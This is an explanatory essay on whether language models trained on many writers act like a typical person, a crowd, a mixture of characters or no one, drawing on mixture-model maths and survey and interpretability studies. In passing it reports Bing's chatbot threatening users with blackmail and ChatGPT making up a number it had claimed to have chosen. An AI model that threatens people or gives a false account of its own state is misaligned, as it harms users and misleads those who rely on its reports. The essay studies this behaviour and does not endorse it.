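# Whether a language model trained on many writers behaves like a typical person, a crowd or no one

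## How a language model learns from many writers

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train these models on text by millions of people who disagreed with one another and differed in character. It is therefore unclear whether a trained model resembles one average person, a crowd whose judgements have been combined, a set of separate characters, or no one at all.

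The answer matters because people already treat these systems much as they treat each other. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that two thirds of the American adults they surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, as the essay *The Language Trap* reports. If a colleague has been honest ten times, it is reasonable to expect honesty the eleventh time, because the colleague is still the same person. Whether the same inference holds for a chatbot depends on what the chatbot is.

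People's fear of chatbots can rest on the same analogy with humans. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and professed love to them, and a human who did this would have revealed something lasting about themselves. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that it is a mistake to think such outbursts reveal an entity with its own agenda. Developers face the problem too, because the right way to make an AI system safe depends a good deal on whether it is more like an inflexible program, an alien or a digital human, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*.

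### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model's context is the text it is processing at a given moment. From the context, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has roughly 250,000 entries in the larger recent models. During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in the document and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would get a slightly higher probability in the same context. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

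*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes each document as its own dataset, in which every token is a label for the context before it. A document containing "2+2=5" has one bad label and many good ones. Training rewards only accurate prediction of what the writer put next, not truth or consistency as such. But accurate prediction requires knowledge. Marks and colleagues note that a model needs some version of the multiplication method to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. To continue a story about two rivals for a promotion, it needs some representation of what each of them wants.

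Developers call this stage pre-training, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. A short opening shows what it has to cope with:

> My job is to

A nurse, a football coach and a debt collector would each finish the same sentence differently. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the characters that language models adopt, gave base models a few sentence openings and classified the kind of speaker that emerged. With so little context, a good base model has to spread its probability over many continuations. If a sentence about a night shift on a hospital ward comes first, most of the probability moves to things a nurse might write.

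The model only produces probabilities for the next token. To generate text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. This process is called sampling, and each draw affects everything after it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Suppose the next draw is "sentient". A plausible continuation must now fit the other beliefs of someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient, even though hardly anyone in the training text held that view. The model had no prior commitment to this belief, which entered the text through a random draw.

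A setting called temperature controls how closely the draws follow the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "teach" 60%, "protect" 30% and "sell" 10%. At temperature 1, the words appear in those proportions. At temperature 0.5, the proportions become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 0 the software always picks "teach". A low temperature can therefore keep the word choices of less common writers out of the output completely, although the model still contains what it learned from them.

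### What the text contains

"Writer" is a loose word for the sources of this text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens by kind of page. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the crawl, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0% and comment sections 8.3%. Fiction, poetry and song lyrics together made up 1.9%, and legal notices 0.6%.

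Only some of the training text is one person stating an opinion. Several people usually work on a privacy policy, and it expresses nobody's temperament. A comment thread puts a dozen people with opposing views into a single document. The author of a short story writes the words of invented characters, including liars and murderers whose views the author may detest. So a model has to continue documents that have no single speaker, as well as the words of speakers who don't correspond to any writer.

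The mix of training text also doesn't reflect how common different opinions are among people, because developers choose what to keep. Wettig and colleagues found that when a widely used filter selects pages for their educational value, the share of encyclopedia-style articles rises from 3.6% to 15.2%, and the share of personal blogs falls to 16.2%. Developers also add material from outside the ordinary web. The training text for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a base model, includes books, legal codes and clinical guidelines.

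A growing part of the training text comes from other language models. Bestvater and colleagues ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026, and 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the figure was over a third. Such detectors misjudge individual pages, so the totals are more reliable than any single result. Developers also deliberately add far more machine-written text. Of the 22 trillion tokens in the main *K2-Horizon* corpus, about 10 trillion are machine-written. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion such tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion came from methods that rephrase existing web text. When an earlier model rephrases a page, the new version presumably keeps most of what the human author claimed but loses most of the author's voice.

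### From base model to assistant

A base model treats a request as another document to continue. Some of this behavior remains in finished products. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally set off a user's message. The model continued as if the sentence were in a programmer's notebook file, filling in the file's technical settings instead of writing a poem.

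Developers can make a base model act as a rough assistant by formatting its context as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. They put sample conversations first in which the assistant is helpful; one early prompt had fourteen. The most likely continuation is then another helpful reply.

Post-training makes this the default. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on feedback about its own replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model the developers did this separately for five kinds of work, including web search and scientific reasoning, and then merged the results. The character that a model plays in conversation after such training is the assistant. (On the persona selection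 model of Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly refines a character that the base model could already produce.)

The base model and the assistant can behave very differently, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. An assistant that always gives the same opinion might do so because its developers trained it to, regardless of what most of the writers thought. The two kinds of model have also become less distinct. The *K2-Horizon* developers put instruction-style data into pre-training and added conversations soon afterwards, well before post-training proper. They warn that models saved partway through have an advantage in comparisons with ordinary base models. An older base model is probably better for studying what prediction alone produces.

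### Four candidate answers

Training rewards a language model for matching how often each continuation occurs. If three writers in ten hold an opinion, the best forecast gives that opinion a 30% probability, which is different from holding a compromise between the writers' opinions. This counts against the view that writers' differences cancel out and leave one typical person, with middling opinions and an ordinary temperament, who speaks whenever the context doesn't call for someone else. That view has some appeal, since a forecaster who knows nothing about a writer does best to expect something common.

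Pooling a crowd's judgements means combining them into one, by averaging them or taking the most common. A pooled judgement can look like a typical person's opinion on any single question. But because each question is pooled separately, the full set of pooled judgements may not match what any one person believes.

On one view, a language model is a collection of a great many separate characters, and the context determines which one is speaking. A character is a set of traits, beliefs and values that persists through a text and predicts what its speaker will say. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who can write as real people, fictional people and AI systems. Andreas argues that if the writers of the training text held incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe or disbelieve anything. He argues that beliefs belong to the individual speakers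 the model represents in a given context.

The view that a language model behaves like **no one** has two versions. The stronger version is that the wording of each question produces its answer, and no lasting traits connect one answer with the next. Shanahan and colleagues, who describe a conversation with a chatbot as "role-play all the way down", hold a weaker version. They accept that recognisable characters appear in the text but deny that anything with beliefs or goals of its own is behind them.

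### One question, asked three ways

In a hypothetical body of text, 30% of the writers think eating meat is wrong and 70% think it isn't. A writer's view on meat usually goes along with their view on leather, hunting and zoos. Someone asks a model trained on this text, "Is it wrong to eat meat?" They ask this once, then again in each of a thousand new conversations. Finally, they ask ten related questions about animals in a single conversation.

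| If the model is like | Asked once | Asked a thousand times afresh | Asked ten related questions in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a typical person | "No" | "No" nearly every time | Answers that fit together, and much the same ten in any other conversation |
| a pooled crowd | "No", as the majority view | "No" nearly every time | The majority's answer to each question, whether or not the ten fit together |
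| separate characters | "Yes" with a chance of 30%, otherwise "no" | About 300 "yes" and 700 "no" | Answers that fit together, but possibly a different ten in the next conversation |
| no one, in the stronger sense | Either, depending on the wording | A split that moves when the wording changes | Answers that don't hang together, so that the first is little help in predicting the rest |

A single "no" fits every row, which is a reason to be cautious about screenshots of a chatbot saying something remarkable. A thousand fresh conversations can distinguish a collection of characters from a typical person or a pooled crowd, but telling a typical person from a pooled crowd requires the ten related questions. No column can separate the weaker "no one" view of Shanahan and colleagues from a belief in separate characters, because both predict the same answers and differ over how to describe them.

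Sampling at temperature 0 spoils the test, because a model that learned a collection of characters then answers "no" all thousand times and looks like a typical person. The experimenter has to sample at temperature 1 or read the probabilities directly. Post-training can produce the same uniformity by favouring one character, which is a reason to test the base model and the assistant separately.

A model's answers within one conversation also tend to be consistent for a reason that doesn't apply to people, which is that its earlier answers are part of its context. Once it has answered "yes" about meat, it is more likely to answer "yes" about leather, even if nothing favoured "yes" beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers the player's questions and at the end names something that fits all its answers.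 If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A human player would have had one object in mind from the start. A chatbot can also settle on one object by writing it down in hidden notes. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that what a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity bound to one conversation's thread, rather than the model in the abstract or a particular machine running it.

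A model can therefore be consistent within a conversation without being consistent across conversations. Andreas produced this pattern on a small scale. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. The first believed a set of statements A, the second believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, every article by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without identifying the authors. The articles the model then generated contradicted each other, but about two thirds of them kept to one set of statements, 31% to A and 33% to B. The remaining 36% fitted only the author who believed everything.

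Real text is much messier than lists of statements, and real models have not always been as consistent. Andreas also quotes a passage about grilled cheese by a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of that period. The narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but two sentences later recalls that she always made it for them when they were a child.

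## A mixture of writers, defined

The view that a language model is a collection of separate characters has an exact form, which statisticians call a mixture. A mixture produces text in two steps. It picks a writer at random, and that writer then writes the whole text. If z stands for a writer, the probability of a text is

p(text | context) = Σ p(text | context, z) × p(z | context)

where the bar means "given" and Σ means adding up the results for every writer z. The factor p(text | context, z) is the probability that writer z would continue the context in this way. The factor p(z | context) is the writer's weight, meaning the probability, judging from the context, that z is the one writing.

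One person can count as several writers in this sense. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses z for a speaker in a particular state, with particular emotions, beliefs and goals. By that definition, a man complaining to his landlord and the same man giving a wedding speech are two components of the mixture.

### Two types of writer

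Suppose that in every training document one person answers a long series of yes-or-no questions. Type A writers produced 70% of the documents and say yes 90% of the time. Type B writers produced the other 30% and say yes 20% of the time. Before the first answer, the chance of a yes is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, although neither type says yes 69% of the time.

If the first answer is yes, type A accounts for 0.63 of that 0.69, so by Bayes' rule its weight rises to 0.63 / 0.69, or 0.91. The chance of another yes is then 0.84. If the first answer is no, type A's weight drops to 0.23 and the chance that the next answer is yes drops to 0.36.

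| Answers so far | Weight of type A | Chance that the next answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| yes | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| yes, yes | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| yes, yes, yes | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| no | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| no, no | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| no, no, no | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| one yes and one no | 0.57 | 0.60 |

With no answers in the context, the forecast reflects the whole crowd. After three answers of the same kind, it is within half a percentage point of the forecast for a single type of writer. This shift comes from the added context, since the trained model doesn't change.

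A model can infer some features of a text sooner than others. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) describes a model inferring first the language of a text, then its genre, its author and the author's attitude. A single word can rule out writers who would never use it, but no amount of text completely rules out writers who use the same words in slightly different proportions.

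Early evidence can also mislead. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on sequences of coin flips, each produced by one coin from a bag of coins with different biases. When they tested the networks on a fair coin, predictions got worse at first, because any first flip makes a biased coin look more likely. For the same reason, a moderate writer presumably looks more extreme than they are in the first few sentences.

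### Why training pushes a model towards a mixture

The standard measure of prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. In the example, a model that forecasts a yes with probability 0.69 has an average error of 0.62 on the first answer, compared with 0.69 for a model that always forecasts 0.5. A model that treats everyone as type A, the more common type, forecasts 0.9 and does worst, with an error of 0.79, because its forecast is far off for type B writers.

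Using the context also lowers the error. On the second answer, a model that still forecasts 0.69 again has an average error of 0.62, while one that updates the weights has an average error of 0.51. Riechers and colleagues show that this holds generally. The expected error is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the data in every context, and data from many separate sources have exactly the form of a mixture.

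This argument concerns only predictions. A network that reached the lowest possible error would make the same predictions as the formula, whether or not anything inside it corresponded to a separate writer.

The argument also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. In practice, most contexts that users type never occurred in training, so the training error doesn't directly constrain predictions there, and a network of limited size doesn't reach a perfect fit. Kang and colleagues therefore claim the result only for an ideal limit, with converged training and representative text.

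The formula also assumes that each document has one writer, which is wrong for a comment thread or a novel. In those cases, z has to represent the whole cast of speakers and which of them is speaking at the moment. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) develops a version of the theory for agents that respond to each other. Even this version fits some text badly because, as Andreas concedes, automated processes with no beliefs or intentions produced it.

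### Averages, committees and blends

An average writer would say yes to each question with probability 0.69, regardless of their earlier answers. Over many documents, this writer and the mixture produce the same share of yeses, but the yeses are spread differently across documents. The average writer says yes to all ten questions in 2% of documents, compared with 24% for the mixture. The average writer's most common score is seven yeses out of ten, which occurs in 27% of their documents but only 4% of the mixture's.

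At every step, the mixture's forecast is a weighted average of what the different writers would do. This differs from forecasting what an average person would do, because the weights change as the text goes on.

A committee votes on each answer before giving it. If type A members hold 70% of the seats, yes wins practically every time. Every document then contains ten yeses, and type B has no effect on the output. Sampling from the mixture at temperature 0 gives the same result in this example, because yes is the more likely first answer and each yes makes the next one more likely.

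A blend is a single speaker with features from several writers, such as one person's politics and another's sense of humour. A strict mixture produces this speaker only if a writer in the training text had both.

An experimenter who gives a mixture a short description of a person and runs the model twice may still get people with incompatible further traits. Kang and colleagues argue that this apparent inconsistency is not an error, because a short description fits many people and each run picks out a different group of them. To stay with one of those people, the experimenter has to add the new traits to the context.

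### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas's imagined encyclopedia is a mixture of writers by construction. The articles his network generated split almost evenly among the three types of author, with slightly more matching the third type, who believed everything in both A and B. A single stray B statement turns an A article into one that only the third type could have written, so occasional errors may explain the excess.

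The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. To look for traces of the author inside it, Andreas trained a simple linear classifier on the network's internal state at the fifth token of each article. The classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. He then set the network's starting state to the average state from A articles. The network produced A-type text 89% of the time and text of the third type the rest of the time. So the network computes something close to the author's type, and what it writes depends on the result.

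This is why Andreas denies that the model as a whole believes anything. The probability that his network gives to a statement from A depends on who seems to be writing. Before the article begins, it depends on how many authors of each type the encyclopedia has, which has no bearing on whether the statement is true.

This conclusion matters much more for disputed statements than for others. If every writer thinks Paris is the capital of France, every component produces the same answer and the weights make no difference. Whether the belief belongs to the model or to the writers is then mostly a matter of wording. The encyclopedia is also the easiest case, because its articles are lists of facts that match the formula exactly.

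### When a model's own words count as evidence

In the yes-or-no example, the answers came from a real writer. When a model generates text, it draws the first answer at random itself, then updates the weights as if a person had written that answer. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong.

They imagine two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on records of the expert, which don't show where the prize was beforehand, only that it was always in the box the expert opened. If the model now chooses in the expert's place, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. The correct probability is one half, because the model, unlike the expert, chose without knowing where the prize was.

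Their remedy is to calculate the weights only from text that came from outside the model, leaving out its own words. They tried both methods in a simulated game with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. They ran each method three times for twenty rounds. When the player treated its own choices as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine. When it ignored them, all three ended up mostly playing the best one.

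But in the yes-or-no example, a model with this remedy would ignore its own answers and keep type A's weight at 0.70. It would answer yes with probability 0.69 every time, just like the average writer. A model's text reads as if one person had written it because the model counts its own words as evidence of who is speaking.

Whether the inference is a mistake depends on what it is about. There is no fact about which type of writer is answering until the model has generated something, so a first yes can't be misleading about that. Ortega and colleagues similarly note that, in the box example, the model's certainty would be justified if opening a box determined where the prize was. A first yes can be misleading about facts about the world, because they don't depend on the draw.

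*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Because people who name an author have usually checked, once the name is in the context the model continues as if somebody had checked, and bases further claims on its guess.

A model can also pick up evidence about how competent the writer is. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave chat models a list of words with a number attached to each and had them keep a running total. The researchers then edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was a hundred turns in, and larger models were no more resistant. On the mixture view, wrong totals are evidence of a careless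 writer, so another wrong total is the most likely continuation. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model that simply copies patterns from its context would also get worse.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not show the effect. Douglas and colleagues also prove, for simple games, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the false inferences in the limit. This suggests that base models are more prone to the problem than finished assistants, whose post-training includes a lot of their own output.

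### An object that nobody has chosen

The same phenomenon occurs in the game of twenty questions, where a chatbot can name a different object each time the player regenerates the final reply. Shanahan and colleagues use the object to stand for the character. They argue that a chatbot has a distribution over roles that narrows as the dialogue goes on, rather than committing to one role at the start as an actor with a script would. They therefore compare it to a performer in improvisational theatre. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, cites an earlier version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which nobody chooses the object beforehand.

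In a stricter test of this point, Shkolnikov (*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, 2026) showed two open models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and had them reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, and the text fully determines the model's state, so one run couldn't hold a different secret from another. When Shkolnikov then asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. But when the context included a randomly drawn choice, the models stuck to it in about 99% of runs. The models could therefore keep a choice, but the instruction to choose had not produced one.

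Users can't see this from the conversation. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes five number-guessing games in which ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number. When asked to reveal it, ChatGPT made up a number in four games and said in the other that it had forgotten.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If someone has a number in mind and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of a yes add up to one. For eleven of the models, the total was 0.05 or less, because they almost always answered no to every number.

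Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models hold no number in mind. A perfect mixture of honest players would also pass the test, without having settled on a number, because the weights of the ten possible numbers add up to one. So most of these models, all of which had been through post-training, weren't behaving like a mixture of honest players either.

In the same study, GPT-4o answered up to 250 yes-or-no questions about a secret object, and it avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. When the researchers told the model at each step what the object was, it still avoided contradictions in only 21% of games, so many of its contradictions must have had a cause other than failing to commit to an object.

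### Evidence that networks track the weights

A network could produce mixture-like text without representing anything like the mixture weights internally. Researchers have looked for these weights inside networks, starting with very simple sources of text. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities, together called a belief state, after each token. The update is the same kind of calculation as in the yes-or-no example, except that the hidden state can change partway through, as if one writer took over from another.

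With three hidden states, the three probabilities mark a point in a triangle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues chose a machine whose possible points form a fractal. They trained a small transformer on the machine's output and looked for a linear rule to turn the network's internal activity into the correct probabilities. The rule they found reproduced the fractal. As a check, they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which text, and the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

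With another machine, many different belief states lead to the same forecast for the next token, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the true belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match) and matched distances between the next-token forecasts much less well (0.31). This matters for a mixture of writers because two writers can agree on the next word but differ in what comes after it.

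*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes the same geometry in recurrent networks, which include Andreas's LSTM. It also appears in full-sized models that were never trained on such machines. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them new. They could read the belief states from the models' internal activity with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they overwrote that part of the activity with an unrelated belief state, the predictions became much worse. But the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle, and strings made from only two or three different letters are very different from what human authors write.

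Two studies come closer to characters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 answers from a given character, such as a narcissist. As the number of answers grew, the chance that the model's next answer fitted the character rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off. A formula based on Bayes' rule predicted these chances with a correlation of 0.98 on data that the researchers had held back. In a true mixture, each additional answer carries the same amount of evidence on average, but to fit Llama's behaviour the formula had to give later answers less weight than earlier ones.

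Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked inside the same model. They represented each of three characters by a direction in the network's internal activity and measured how much of each was present. With no statements in the context, each character's share was one third. After 128 statements by one character, that character's share was 0.95. These shares can't be checked against a known correct answer, and Yan and colleagues didn't test whether changing them would change what Llama writes.

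Researchers tested this on small transformers trained on three artificial sources. When they set each source's share in the model's internal state by hand, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of the three sources. An internal state halfway between two sources therefore represents uncertainty about which one is active, rather than a character that blends the two.

Yan and colleagues also trained networks on three common sources and a growing number of rare ones. With few rare sources, the networks matched a new sequence to a source from training. As the number grew, they increasingly estimated the source's statistics from the sequence itself, so they could handle sources that had never appeared in training. A model trained on millions of writers presumably does a good deal of this, so it wouldn't need to keep a list of them all and could continue a stranger's text without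 matching it to a writer from training.

Keeping a separate weight for every kind of writer would also require a very large number of weights. Ten traits with two values each give 1,024 kinds of writer, but if the traits are independent, ten probabilities are enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) and *Beliefs in feedback* provide evidence that transformers do track independent factors separately. But among real writers, traits tend to go together. A network that tracked such traits separately would sometimes combine them in ways that no writer did, and its text would then be a blend of writers rather than the work of a single one, as it would be under a strict mixture.

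## Whether the average of many people is a person

A language model could resemble a typical person in three senses. The mean person has the average value of every trait in a population, and the modal person has the most common value of every trait. A sampled person is a real individual picked at random, so their combination of traits actually occurs.

A street of five neighbours shows how a mean person, a modal person and a sampled person can differ. Ana has no children and works 60 hours a week, Ben has none and works 50, and Carla has one and works 55. Dev has three children, Eva has four, and neither has a paid job. The mean person has 1.6 children and works 33 hours, although nobody on the street works close to 33 hours. The modal person, who has the most common value of each trait, has no children and no job, although both neighbours without jobs have large families. Only a person sampled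 from the street is certain to have a combination of traits that one of the neighbours has.

### The average man

The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet introduced the "average man" in an 1835 book, according to History of Information's *Quetelet's Statistical Study of the "Average Man"*. He had noticed that the average of a large group tends to stay stable as long as the underlying causes do, even if the members differ greatly. He also thought that the average man, if perfectly determined, would be "a kind of beauty", and that any departure from him would be deformity or disease. *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science 1796–1874* (2016) recounts that his contemporaries derided this idea.

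The French mathematician A. A. Cournot raised a more basic problem in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843). Someone average in every respect may be impossible, just as averaging the sides of many right triangles need not produce a right triangle. Suppose two right triangles each have a long side of 13 cm, but one is 5 cm wide and 12 cm high and the other is 12 cm wide and 5 cm high. Averaging their widths, heights and long sides gives 8.5, 8.5 and 13 cm. A right triangle with two short sides of 8.5 cm has a long side of about 12 cm, so the average triangle has an angle of about 100 degrees instead of a right angle.

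Averaging the sides of different right triangles usually doesn't produce a right triangle, because the rule that links the sides involves squares. Averaging does preserve rules that only add and subtract. If everyone's savings equal their income minus their spending, then average savings equal average income minus average spending. The links between a person's beliefs, habits and temperament are probably not that simple.

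Even where an average person is possible, there may not be one. Gilbert Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for average men among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel, using ten body measurements that matter for clothing. He counted a man as average on a measurement if it was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, roughly the middle 25–30% of the group. By this standard, 1,055 men were of average height. Of these, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of those 302 had an average sleeve length. Adding the next six measurements one at a time left 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2 men, and adding the tenth left none.

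Body measurements tend to be correlated, which made average men less rare. If the measurements had been unrelated, Daniels's figures imply that only about 80 men would have been average on the first three, instead of 143. The result also depends on the width of the band that counts as average, which Daniels concedes is arbitrary. With a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean, about 90 men would be average on all ten measurements even if these were unrelated. But each additional trait excludes more people, and a personality has far more than ten traits.

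Many economists' models of a whole economy replace all consumers with one "representative" individual, whose choices stand for everyone's combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified and often leads to wrong conclusions, even if every consumer chooses rationally. Suppose half of all households spend any extra money and the other half save it. A representative household would spend half of it, which is correct if the government pays every household $100. If the government pays only the households that spend, the predicted spending is half the actual amount.

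Jackson and Yariv's *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* shows that a representative with the same kind of preferences as the population exists only under strong restrictions. One restriction is that each person's satisfaction must rise linearly with what they receive, so that a tenth slice of cake is worth as much as the first. As with the triangles, averaging is safe only when the relationships are linear.

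### Asking a model to choose a letter

A model that behaves like a mean or modal person would give much the same answer in each new conversation, while one that samples a different person each time would give answers that differ as often as real people's do. Researchers can check which of these a base model resembles by asking it survey questions that thousands of people have already answered.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and recorded the probability of each answer letter. The models strongly favoured "A", whatever answer it stood for. This may be because English sentences often begin with "A". When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, small models favoured "I" instead.

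The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options, to cancel out any preference for one position. The base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on every question. Americans do split almost evenly on whether they are male or female, but most answer "no" when asked if they gave birth in the past year.

This also cast doubt on earlier claims about whom the models represent. Previous researchers had found that base models' opinions were closest to those of Americans with low incomes and moderate politics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' own answers were the closest to an even split.

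People's survey answers also depend on wording, but in known ways, such as a tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested nine models for five such effects in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), and no model matched people on all five. Every model also changed its answers in response to typos or scrambled letters, which make no difference to people. The most human-like was Llama 2 70B, a base model. Taken alone, these results favour the view that there is no one there in the stronger sense, since the form of the question seems to produce the answer.

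### Letting a model write freely

Kang and colleagues reached almost the opposite result with a different kind of test. They compared seven base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which had been trained further to follow requests. Each model received the beginning of a real conversation and wrote the next message by one of the human participants, eight times. The conversations came from five collections, including Reddit threads, people's chats with AI systems and travel planning.

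They compared these messages with the real ones using a score called MAUVE, which is close to 1 when two collections contain similar kinds of text in similar proportions. On the three collections where they report it, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 and the instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower. The base models also assigned the human messages about as much probability as their own, whereas the tuned models assigned far more to their own.

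In the travel-planning conversations, a person has a private list of wishes and an assistant helps them plan a trip. When the assistant opened one conversation by asking how they were, the human and the base model each replied that they were fine, but the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, the tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

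The advantage did not hold in every comparison. When Kang and colleagues also compared the order in which speakers did things such as giving information or making a request, the tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B was about as close to people as its base version, or closer.

Both sets of results can be right, because the two tests give the model very different text to continue. In training text, a question with lettered options presumably appears most often in a quiz or exam, where the next letter depends on which option is correct. A question about the respondent's sex has no correct option, and nothing in the context indicates who is answering, so an even split may be a sensible forecast of the letter. A conversation is much more like ordinary training text, and it includes earlier messages by the person whose next message the model has to write.

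If this explanation is correct, base models should do better on surveys when they answer in their own words. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 59 questions from a Pew survey about the economy. The researchers put each question in an interview and let three base models and their post-trained versions reply freely, a hundred times per question. Another language model then matched each reply to one of the survey's four options. In every comparison, the base model's answers were closer to the human answers than its post-trained version's were.

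The match was modest in absolute terms. When the interview didn't describe the respondent, 24–25% of a base model's answers would have had to move to another option to match the human proportions, about the same as for an even split across the four options (25%). The base models did better than an even split on how far the answers would have to move, averaging about 0.39 steps along the scale per answer, compared with 0.55. When a base model gave one option too many answers, the excess usually belonged on a neighbouring option.

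These figures still rule out a single typical person. The 25% for an even split implies that, on average, no option attracted more than about half of the human respondents. A respondent who always gave the most common answer would therefore have at least half of their answers in the wrong place, about twice as many as the base models. (Assistants are often closer to such a fixed respondent. When Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer a question as the same person 50 times, it never varied in 57% of cases.)

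The base models also adapted to the person they were writing as. When the respondent had first described themselves as, for example, a Democrat or very conservative, the models' answers differed between groups in roughly the same pattern as real people's, though only about 70% as much. But 13–21% of the base models' replies didn't fit any of the options, and excluding them may have changed the proportions.

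Grief-Albert and colleagues also repeated the test with lettered options, and the largest Qwen3 base model they tried came out close to an even split. A smaller Qwen3 model did better, so lettered options hide more of what some base models have learned than of what others have. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used lettered options with 20 sets of human data. The best base model scored 15.9 on a scale where an even split scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100.

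Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a finished assistant, had the top score of 40.8, but its task was to state what percentage of people would choose each option. A pollster can do this well without being a typical voter, so the score isn't evidence that the assistant resembles the population. On the questions that divided people most, base models did better than their tuned versions.

The largest test used psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability models gave to each participant's actual responses. Base models did slightly better than post-trained ones, and newer base models did better than older ones. But adding facts such as the participant's age, nationality and education made almost no difference. If a model works like a mixture of writers, these facts should change how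 much weight each writer gets. They may have added little because the context already contained the participant's earlier responses, which are more direct evidence.

### From single answers to whole people

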